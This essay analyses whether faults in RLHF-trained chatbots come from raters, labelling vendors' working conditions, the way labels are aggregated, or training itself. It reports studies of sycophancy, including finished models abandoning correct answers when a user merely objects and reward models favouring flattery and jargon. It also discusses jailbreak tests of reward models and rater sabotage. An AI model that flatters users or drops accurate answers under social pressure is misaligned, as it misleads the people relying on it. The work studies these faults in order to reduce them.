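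Every base model shifted towards a claim placed before the question, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger described as usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this order. Across ten comparisons between kinds of claim, the base model and the finished model trained from it agreed on the direction in 196 of 200 cases. Mentioning option B without endorsing it also made the models more likely to choose it, so part of the shift was not deference. Giving weight to a professor's opinion is often reasonable, and is common in text written by people.

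All the trained versions, however, gave in to objections more than their base models did. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, while the finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and before preference training began. In Tülu 3, it was strongest after fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. Preference labels therefore cannot be the only source of either behaviour, though in some models they made the habit worse. The main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter, so larger models that reason before answering may behave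 differently.

### How much the labels still explain

A defender of the rater explanation can reply that reward models learn to favour features partly because those features correlate with the labels. When only one of two responses in the Skywork training data used a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time, and reward models trained on that data favoured lists about as much as people do. The labels leaned only slightly towards jargon, but training may have amplified that lean, as Shapira and colleagues argue it does for agreement.

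The reply works well for lists and partly for jargon, but poorly for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that length had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices in their experiment, where people usually chose the shorter response. The reward models favoured the longer one anyway. They may have learned this from cases where a longer answer was better for another reason, such as containing more information. If so, the labels were right and the reward models generalised wrongly from them.

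Over-optimisation is simpler to remedy than biased labels, because developers who monitor real quality can try to stop training near its peak. A bias in the labels would still affect the model at that point. The training process can therefore be the main source of faults only if developers train past the peak or if some faults grow while overall quality is still rising. The second is plausible, because average quality can improve while one habit gets worse. Sharma and colleagues followed a 52-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning and found that it increasingly tailored its feedback and answers to what users seemed to want, but its tendency to repeat users' mistakes showed no clear trend.

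Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a fix that bears on both explanations. They made 1,500 new comparisons that favored a sound response over one they had padded, made vague or filled with jargon, then trained the reward models further on them. Afterward, the models chose the response with jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human rate, and the longer response 45.2% of the time, still above the human rate. Their scores on a general test of reward models fell by only about 0.9%.

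A few better-chosen comparisons removed most of the reward models' excess preference for jargon, without the original raters having to change their minds. The old labels included too few cases in which jargon counted against a response. Raters could not have filled that gap by being more careful, because the developer decides which pairs they see.

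## The case that the companies organising the rating are the main source

Besides choosing which pairs raters see, a developer works with its labelling vendor to set the pay, the time allowed for each task, the guidelines and the question raters answer. Critics of these companies argue that many "rater errors" result from these decisions. Suppose the rater in the cold example has five minutes to compare two long responses, earns nothing for extra time, and works from guidelines that do not mention false premises. This rater will probably choose the friendly answer with the tidy table, as would most people in the same job. If the critics are right, changing these conditions should change the labels even when the raters stay the same.

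### Who decides what counts as an error

Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021), in *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, object to the idea of "worker bias". They argue that research on it assumes that every item has a true label, that workers are free enough to depart from it, and that their own judgement makes the data worse. The "true" label is usually whatever the client's instructions say it is, and workers who ignore those instructions risk a ban from the platform. Researchers who measure bias as departure from the client's categories do not examine who chose those categories.

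Their opening example, which involves no raters, is from 2015, when Facebook's software rejected the names of hundreds of Indigenous North Americans as not real. More varied training data might have fixed the software, but people at the company had already decided that users needed "real" names and what counted as one.

The same researchers interviewed data workers in Venezuela and Argentina. One was a retired Venezuelan woman whose monthly pension was worth about one US dollar. The Argentine workers earned about $1.80 an hour. People who depend this much on a job have good reason not to question an instruction that looks wrong, so the client may never hear about the flaw.

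*Studying Up Machine Learning Data* is a commentary rather than an experiment, and it appeared before ChatGPT. Its argument fits tasks with detailed rules better than tasks such as comparing two poems, which leave raters much more room for personal bias. Developers collect preferences largely because they cannot write down a rule for such judgements. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers also trusted an authoritative tone without being instructed to, an error that a company could have caught but did not introduce.

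### Experiments on instructions, pay and fatigue

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from a task much simpler than rating chatbots. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) had 307 people label 100 photographs of building entrances as accessible or not accessible by wheelchair. One group's rules required no steps, a doorstep of at most 2 cm, and a handrail on any ramp. A second group's rules left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail. The third group was told only that an accessible entrance is one that wheelchair users could enter without help.

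The groups labelled 85.6%, 76.8% and 74.9% of the photographs correctly. The researchers estimated that having the full rules made about three times as much difference as having a degree and six times as much as previous annotation experience.

One of the researchers produced the correct answers by applying the full rules. An annotator who had only the one-sentence standard and accepted a ramp without a handrail would therefore lose a mark for breaking a rule they had never seen. The 11-point gap is thus a poor measure of how well people judged the entrances, but it also illustrates the critics' point, because some of these "errors" were errors only under a rule that the annotators did not have.

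Pay made less difference. Half of the annotators could earn a £3 bonus for accuracy on top of a £4.50 fee. They spent 27% longer on each photograph than the others and got 80.1% right, compared with 78.2%. The bonus helped most clearly when people also had the full rules.

Other studies of pay disagree. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 workers to four payment schemes for a spot-the-difference task. Higher flat pay improved their work, and pay tied to performance improved it more. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a set of crowdsourcing tools, cites some studies in which quality rose with pay, one in which it rose and then fell, and several in which it stayed the same. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace said that very high rates make people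 rush to finish as many tasks as possible before other workers take the rest, which could explain the fall.

Long stretches of work may also change the labels. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more also became more common, mainly for two of the three annotators, in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few to generalise from, and the later batches may have contained more texts of one kind.

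This sort of fatigue would also poorly explain flattery. A tired rater who keeps clicking the left-hand response adds only random error, provided the developer shuffles the order of the responses. Working conditions can explain a model's particular faults only if they bias many raters in the same direction.

### Deadlines at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies Google with raters for its AI products. Much of the public evidence about their work comes from the workers themselves. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the non-profit TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. One GlobalLogic contractor described checking facts all day under close monitoring, with five minutes for each task. Another worker recalled the man in charge of Google's rating projects telling staff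 to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project.

The median wage across all the vendors in the survey was $15 an hour. About 69% of respondents had jobs that set an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. Only 14% found the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and only 13% said their training was always adequate for the tasks they received. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the responses that came up.

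One change of policy could plausibly produce a shared bias. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised responses if they lacked the expertise to judge them. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A rater with no medical knowledge could have skipped the question about antibiotics under the old policy, but under the new one might judge the responses on tone and layout, where response B does well. Many raters in that position would favour the same response, though whether they did is unknown.

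Workers with grievances were probably more likely to answer the survey, because a union helped run it and recruited people through social media and worker networks. Respondents also included search raters and content moderators, whose jobs differ from comparing chatbot responses. But other accounts describe similar pressure. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Fired as Company Clamps Down on Organizing* (2025) includes complaints about strict time limits that put speed before quality.

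Some GlobalLogic workers also say they cannot safely complain. A labour filing covered in Fortune's *Alphabet AI Workers Illegally Silenced Pay Complaint Alleges* (2025) concerned the company's new "social spaces" policy. A task lead on a team of Google "super-raters" says GlobalLogic introduced the policy after the lead circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. If these allegations are true, they fit Miceli and colleagues' argument that insecure workers cannot easily report problems with the task.

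Conditions also vary within a single vendor. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, told the union's researchers they had five minutes to read, grade and comment on an essay-length text. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes another Outlier worker who rated real chats with a rubric, mostly in 30-minute blocks, and looked up scientific facts. Her projects usually paid $17 to $20 an hour, and a colleague earned about $35. Not all raters in the industry, therefore, are rushed and badly paid.

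### Project Lily

In September 2026, the technology site 404 Media published *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), which reported that OpenAI had hundreds of contractors reading and rating answers to real ChatGPT prompts. Cox had seen leaked material showing how OpenAI instructs its raters, including the instruction guides, some of the prompts and the rating system.

A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of responses from ChatGPT. Sometimes the contractor also sees a summary of the user's earlier requests. One guide defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, helps accurately, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The internal documents show that OpenAI wants the contractors' work to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself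 as a person.

These details come from documents rather than anonymous testimony. Anthropic separately confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Project Lily only partly supports the critics. Lambert had noted that developers often forget to include sycophancy in their labelling criteria, but here OpenAI was trying to reduce it, so a contractor who rewarded flattery would be working against the project's aim. However, OpenAI evidently believes that the design of the rating task affects how much its model flatters people, which is part of what the critics claim. Each contractor must also still decide how much warmth counts as "appropriately warm".

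### A question that discards the reasons

Preference labels lose some information even when raters have good pay, plenty of time and clear guidelines. Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that "which response is better?" makes raters combine accuracy, tone, length, safety and much else into one choice. A rater who picks a response because it is accurate gives the same label as one who picks it because it is friendly. Cheng thinks this is why reward models reward agreement as if it were quality, and that collecting more preference data cannot fix it.

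Cheng proposes asking what is wrong with a response instead. A false statement or a failure to follow an instruction can be checked without weighing it against everything else. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may not reduce to lists of errors, and offers no new experiments.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced reward models' preference for jargon, which suggests that the argument goes too far, because comparisons can supply the missing information if the developer picks the right pairs. Asking about errors doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Hosking and colleagues' workers were looking for factual errors and still missed most of those in the authoritative-sounding responses.

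Forcing raters to answer also causes a problem when they have no opinion, because a rating form without an "I don't know" option records a guess in the same way as a firm preference. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Survey researchers have long known that people often answer questions they have no view on, and that adding an "I don't know" option can change the results dramatically.

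Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so it is hard to blame on carelessness. They also report that personal traits explained little or none of it, so a developer could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. The data came from research projects rather than commercial vendors, so harsh vendor deadlines cannot be the explanation. The form of the question and ordinary human inconsistency remain plausible causes.

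### Whether strain could bias raters in one direction

Working conditions can produce flattery only if they do more than make raters careless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters who spend long periods under stress, or reading distressing material, may come to prefer responses that immediately acknowledge feelings, validate the user unconditionally and delay practical advice. If many raters work under the same strain, their preferences could shift together.

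A short formula describes the effect on the labels:

observed preference = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share of raters who would choose a response without the strain, f is the fraction of labels made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the probability of choosing that response. Suppose unstrained raters would split evenly, strained raters produce a fifth of the labels, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. The observed preference for that response is then 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its advantage in the reward model.

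Shared conditions also make such a shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate of the average shift much less certain, though it does not make the shift itself larger.

These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a way to look for rater state bias but does not measure it. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and the researchers acknowledge that little is known about strain among people who compare responses. The most direct of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to disturbing content. Testing it would require individual work histories, which companies do not publish.

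Outsiders could run the proposed pilot, which would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3. But it would test only whether the measures of emotional style are reliable and distinguish between kinds of prompt and stages of training. Even a clear result would not show that human raters had been under strain, because GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the new comparisons used to train Tülu 3.

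### Raters who cheat or sabotage

Some raters break the rules on purpose. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on internal documents and interviews, and the documents support different claims from the interviews.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Projects can include more than 10,000 contractors | Internal document |
| People who review contractors' work may not use AI or AI-detection tools, and may not explain why they suspect someone | Internal document |
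| Vendors have dismissed contractors for using AI | Two anonymous contractors, one of whom said it happened "all the time" |
| One contractor used AI and lost the job | The contractor's account, with what they presented as a termination letter |
| One rater chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst | One anonymous contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies |

The document calls detection tools unreliable and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work instead. It says the signs are kept secret because contractors who know them can hide them more easily. But this secrecy leaves an honest contractor who falls under suspicion with little to argue against. One of the signs is finishing very quickly, so a vendor that pressed raters for speed could also make them look suspicious.

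Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Better conditions might not stop all of this. The contractor who lost the job wanted "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work, so a more rewarding job might have helped. The contractor who picked the worst answers wanted to damage the models, and higher pay seems unlikely to change that.

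But sabotage is a poor explanation for the faults that people complain about. If 80% of labels favour the accurate response about colds, and one rater in twenty starts choosing the worse response every time, the share falls to 76%. The reward gap shrinks from about 1.4 to 1.2, and the accurate response still gets the higher reward. Sabotage on this scale would reverse only close comparisons, such as one where honest raters split 52 to 48. It also would not particularly favour flattery.

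Raters who secretly let a language model choose are a more serious problem, because the model's biases are then recorded as human preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, language models acting as judges favoured flattery far more than people did. Nobody has published the share of raters who do this, but if it were one in five, and the model chose flattering responses 80% of the time, those responses would win 56% of comparisons instead of 50%. Raters who cheat this way can end up sharing the same bias, and may agree with one another more as a result.

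### From working conditions to the finished model

The companies' defenders can point out that none of these studies trained a language model on labels from people working under different conditions. The experiments on instructions and pay used photographs and puzzles, and the surveys recorded workers' opinions. Raters who have no time to check facts could plausibly rely on confident wording instead. Hosking and colleagues' workers made that kind of mistake, but the researchers who found the missed errors differed from them in expertise and motivation as well as time, so the comparison cannot show how much time pressure mattered.

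Bias also appears where there is no employer. Chatbot Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers with no deadline, yet their votes showed the strongest lean towards invalid moral claims in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis. Raters can therefore reward flattery even without bad working conditions.

The critics could answer that someone at a company decided to train on such votes, just as the developers of OLMo 3 decided to pair a large model's responses with a tiny model's. That is true, but the claim then becomes too broad to test, because developers also choose the reward model, the training method and when to stop. The narrower claim about pay, time and guidelines can be tested. For example, a developer could give the same pairs to two randomly chosen groups of raters, allow one group five minutes and the other thirty, and train a separate model on each group's labels.

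## How much of the disagreement between raters is error

Anyone who ran that experiment would still have to decide which group's labels were better. Developers often judge labels by how well raters agree, assuming that disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Mistakes are sometimes the cause, but raters also disagree because they want different things or understood the question differently, and some have no real opinion and pick a response anyway.

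### What an agreement rate can show

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% implies that raters are about 75% accurate, and agreement of 73% implies about 84%. On these assumptions, the early RLHF projects that reported agreement of 63% to 77% had fairly good labels. If raters are right 75% of the time, a majority vote of five is right about 90% of the time.

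A shared misconception can produce the same figure, though, since raters who are right only 25% of the time also agree on 63% of comparisons. Raters who make no mistakes but differ in taste would agree just as often if 75% of them prefer the shorter response and 25% the longer one.

The calculation also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. If all the raters get the same 26% of comparisons right and guess on the rest, they again agree 63% of the time, but their average accuracy is 63% instead of 75%.

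Whether a disagreement is an error depends on what the label is supposed to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play. They may stand in for the developer, so the right answer is whatever the developer would have chosen. They may provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, if they are a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority to decide how the model should behave. Agreement is a reasonable test of raters who stand in for the developer or report a fact, but a poor test of people who represent a range of opinion, because they shouldn't be expected to agree.

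A rater comparing the two answers about a cold may be doing all of this at once, but records only one choice. Whether antibiotics work on viruses is a question of fact, whether the model should send people to a doctor is a question of the developer's policy, and the right length is a matter of taste.

Published preference datasets often give only a combined label for each pair, which hides how much raters disagreed. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual labels behind two datasets built mainly on real users' requests.

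| Dataset | Raters per pair | Agreement corrected for chance | Pairs where raters favoured different responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 | 0.27 | 39% |
| HelpSteer2 | 3 to 5 | 0.39 | 24% |

The last column leaves out pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference. Disagreement is common by either measure. The original public release of HelpSteer2 shows less of it because that release excludes the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

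### Plain mistakes

To look for mistakes, labels can be checked against an outside judgement. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight highly ranked reward models to score every pair in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset in which raters chose the more helpful or the less harmful of two responses. All eight models gave the rejected response the higher score in 7.1% of pairs, and between five and seven did so in another 18.7%. Most of the models' scores therefore went against the rater's choice in about 26% of pairs. The share was 39% for harmlessness and 21% for helpfulness.

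Three people then re-examined 160 of the pairs, 40 from each of four levels of agreement with the models. Unlike the original raters, they could answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices. Yeh and colleagues used these explanations to sort the doubtful cases by cause.

| Cause | All eight models and most of the three people opposed the label | Most of the three called both responses bad | The three disagreed with one another |
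|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

In one case where all eight models opposed the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The original rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys. (Possibly the rater liked the joke.)

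The 64% comes from at most 40 pairs and covers only cases where people and models both judged the label wrong. Even if people had agreed with the models every time, this kind of mislabelling would affect only about 4.5% of the dataset (64% of 7.1%). There may be other mistakes among the labels that some of the models agreed with.

The contrast between 64% and 2% also comes partly from how the categories are defined. Other readers can easily agree about a plain mistake, so such mistakes seldom appear among the pairs they disagree on. We therefore can't conclude from the 2% that raters who disagree are rarely careless.

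When both responses are bad, the problem lies with the model that wrote them. If both explain how to cheat in an exam, for instance, a rater who must choose the less harmful one may have no basis for choosing. A more careful rater would face the same problem, because the original form had no option for rejecting both responses. Such pairs were common in the harmlessness data, which helps explain why reward models' predictions disagreed with more of the labels there.

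Reward models are a strange standard for judging raters because they learn from raters. At least five of the eight were trained on Anthropic-HH, including some of the labels they were used to check, which could hide mistakes. Six were also trained on another dataset, UltraFeedback, so disagreement with a label by all eight is much weaker evidence than eight independent judgments would be. On the hard comparisons in a standard test of reward models, the eight scored between 50.7% and 76.8%, where guessing would score 50%.

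A label that all eight models reject could also be sound, if the rater disliked the kind of jargon or padding that Bharadwaj and colleagues' reward models favoured more than people did. The three people's judgements are some protection against this, because they opposed a label more often when more models opposed it. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that even highly ranked reward models may not match what people want. They used the results to build a cleaned version of the dataset, HH-Clean.

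### Taste, criteria and unclear requests

When the three people disagreed, it was almost always because they had different thresholds, they had different criteria, or the question was subjective. People with different thresholds agreed about what was wrong with a response but not about how much it mattered. People with different criteria valued different qualities. For example, when a user asked how to get laundry cleaner, one response gave general advice and the other asked a list of questions first, and a person could reasonably prefer either. Subjective questions, such as whether to recommend shopping or Legoland to a visitor to San Diego, had no answer that suited everyone.

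Zhang and colleagues found much the same in their two datasets. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset, and a pair could have more than one.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
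| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The table omits three less common causes, all involving refusals. One unclear request was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response introduced itself as a reliable server, while the other agreed to play along and displayed a command prompt. Raters could reasonably disagree about which the user wanted.

The "errors" in the last row are false statements or broken text in the responses. Raters may disagree over a false statement because one of them missed it, which is a mistake, or because both saw it and only one thought it mattered, which isn't. The 14% and 24% therefore don't measure how often raters were wrong, although they presumably include some cases where a rater missed an error.

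Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and that rater error explains much less. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that most contested pairs contain something people could reasonably disagree about. None of their ten causes of disagreement is carelessness, and nearly any two responses differ in length, so a rater who carelessly picks the shorter one appears to prefer brevity. Identifying the causes also required judgement. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6.

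### Raters who disagree with themselves

Asking a rater the same question again later can help separate taste from carelessness, because someone with settled tastes should give the same answer. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study of four language tasks in which people answered inconsistently about 25% of the time.

If preference labels were equally unstable, that instability would account for much of the disagreement between raters. Two people with identical views who each contradict themselves 25% of the time would also disagree with each other 25% of the time, assuming two options and independent slips. Raters who agree on 63% of comparisons disagree on 37%, so about two-thirds of their disagreement could arise even if their views were identical. Their settled views would have to differ on about 24% of comparisons to produce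 the rest. This is only a rough guide, because the 25% comes from other kinds of task.

These figures and the finding that taste lies behind most disagreements can both be right. A rater is likely to waver most when the two responses are close and only taste separates them. A rater who mildly prefers short answers might choose the shorter one 60% of the time. The other 40% of their choices would look like mistakes in a repeat test and like differences of taste in a comparison with other raters.

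Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' answers into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but answers anyway.
- A constructed preference is a view the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
- A measurement artefact results from a faulty task or a rater who misread it.
- A genuine preference is one the rater would express again on another day and in answer to a differently worded question.

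They looked for these types in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem either balanced or evasive. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a response that just repeated the prompt, and probably had not read it properly the first time.

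Since the researchers examined only inconsistent scores, the 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are among all labels. The researchers also classified the cases partly by content. They counted all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges.

A second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests were worded differently but meant nearly the same thing. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

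| Request | Average harm rating for each wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

The second and third rows show the difference between random error and shared bias. For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores sharply, but in both directions, so the average barely moved. For the reactor, the new wording lowered the average by 15 points. Only one of the three pairs shows this effect, so it is hard to tell how often wording moves a whole group. In addition, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and a rater might reasonably think that a request to ignore alarms sounds worse than one to suppress an automatic shutdown.

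Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifted mean ratings by 13.2 points. But 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points.

The first figure comes from a simulation that took majority votes among five raters at a time. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. The researchers don't show how they got 18.6% from these counts. They also didn't try splitting the raters at random, which would have changed some close verdicts too.

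For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across prompts in general. This also differs from a repeat test. Someone who carefully separates trivial privacy requests from serious ones can count as inconsistent, while someone who rates all of them 95 counts as consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. Removing the inconsistent raters might discard careful judgements along with careless ones, and the researchers leave open whether this would produce a better reward model.

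### Whether the rater or the form is at fault

A rater who gives 47 to a response that only repeats the question was probably careless. Most of the other evidence points at least partly to how developers and researchers collect labels. Ghafouri and colleagues found that large inconsistencies were routine among ordinary raters.

Xu and Jurgens note that the order of items can shift people's answers and that finer scales produce more variation. On a 100-point scale, a rater's score can change by 15 points even when the rater still prefers the same response. Some of the inconsistency in PRISM might therefore disappear if raters only had to choose between two responses, although this simpler form would not help a rater who has no preference.

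The form can also cause disagreements that a repeat test won't detect. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean supportive. Both would repeat their choices reliably, and each would correctly answer the question as they understood it. In the cold example, the first would choose the accurate response A and the second might choose the friendly response B. A developer could adapt the model to different users if the raters valued different things, but would need to fix the instructions if they had only read "helpful" differently.

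Some developers deliberately leave words like "better" undefined. Yeh and colleagues followed the original Anthropic procedure and gave their three re-examiners no strict definition, so that people could use their own judgement. This can be a sensible way to learn what people value, but a developer who chooses it can't count every difference of interpretation as rater error.

### What training does with real differences

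Even when raters disagree without anyone making an error, a reward model gives each response a single score. In principle, the scores could still show that raters were divided, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns an even split into a gap of zero between the two responses' scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training reward models on each dataset and measuring the gap between the two scores in new pairs of responses.

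For one reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34, nearly as large as when they agreed on a winner. When small gaps were used to identify these contested pairs, conventional reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Training on every individual label instead of the majority's choice did not help. Models that predicted a range of scores for each response did somewhat better, at 0.55 to 0.65.

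Replacing raters with a language model doesn't solve this. A language model judge picked a winner in 74% of the contested MultiPref pairs, about as often as in the pairs where people agreed (73%). When people were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge picked the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how such differences affect a reward model that gives each response a single score. It uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what they know, or which instructions they followed. If hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every response, the model should still rank responses by their average value to people, but that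 ranking may be wrong if hidden context affects some responses more than others.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off, and mentioning the grant loses each of them 1 point of value but gives each low-income student 10. The average gain is 1.2 points per student. But 80% of the labels favor answers that omit the grant, so the reward model learns to score those answers higher.

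This is the loss of information that Casper and colleagues described, and more labels cannot restore it. If the grant information were worth only 2 points to low-income students, the labels would be the same, but mentioning the grant would lower the average by 0.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

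They also prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the standard method instead ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The ranking can depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose 60% of people want a short answer about colds and 40% want a full explanation, and the developer adds a third response that pads the explanation with irrelevant history.

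| Response | Chance of beating the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Full explanation | 40% (short answer) and 100% (padded version) | 70% |
| Padded explanation | 40% (short answer) and 0% (full explanation) | 20% |

In this example, everyone prefers the full explanation to the padded one, and the people who want a full explanation prefer even the padded version to the short answer. Without the padded response, the short answer wins by 60 to 40. Adding it puts the full explanation first, although nobody's opinion has changed. The people who want a short answer could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer the padded explanation to the full one. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, and the false labels would be very hard to tell from ordinary errors.

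Other rules have drawbacks too. Ranking responses by their average value would help the low-income students but give great influence to anyone with extreme preferences. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, uses social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine individual preferences, to explain that no method is perfect. A developer therefore has to choose one, either deliberately or by accepting the default.

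The right way to combine raters' labels depends on what the labels are for. Coyne argues that a majority vote can be defended for a matter of fact, because many fairly reliable judges are more likely to be right together than alone. If the labels are meant to capture a community's standards, the developer wants to know the percentage on each side. If raters are supposed to have authority over the model, the choice of rule is a question of fairness. Justifying the labels by the raters' authority also requires a representative sample of the public, so it is hard for a company to do if it selects raters for agreeing with its own researchers.

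Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the practical effect with Anthropic-HH. Raters had instructions to choose the more helpful response in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, without including in the third model's data which instructions applied to which label. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

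| Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched raters' choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model ranked the harmful answer higher about a quarter of the time. This could happen even with careful raters, because someone following the helpfulness instructions could correctly choose a response that someone following the harmlessness instructions would correctly reject. Another version used the same labels, including their disagreements, but estimated a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end. It ranked the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time and was nearly as accurate on helpfulness (66.2%).

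## Whether optimisation creates faults or amplifies those in the labels

Raters favour agreement only mildly, yet some finished models agree with users' mistakes much of the time. Shapira and colleagues explain how a mild preference could have this effect. They argue that raters' preferences determine whether training makes a model more or less agreeable, while the strength of the training and the model's starting habits determine how much it changes. They also conclude that the root cause lies in the preference data. Their mathematics supports their account of how a bias grows, but they assume much of their conclusion about where it starts.

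### How training multiplies a small bias

In the ideal case, RLHF reweights the base policy's responses:

new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

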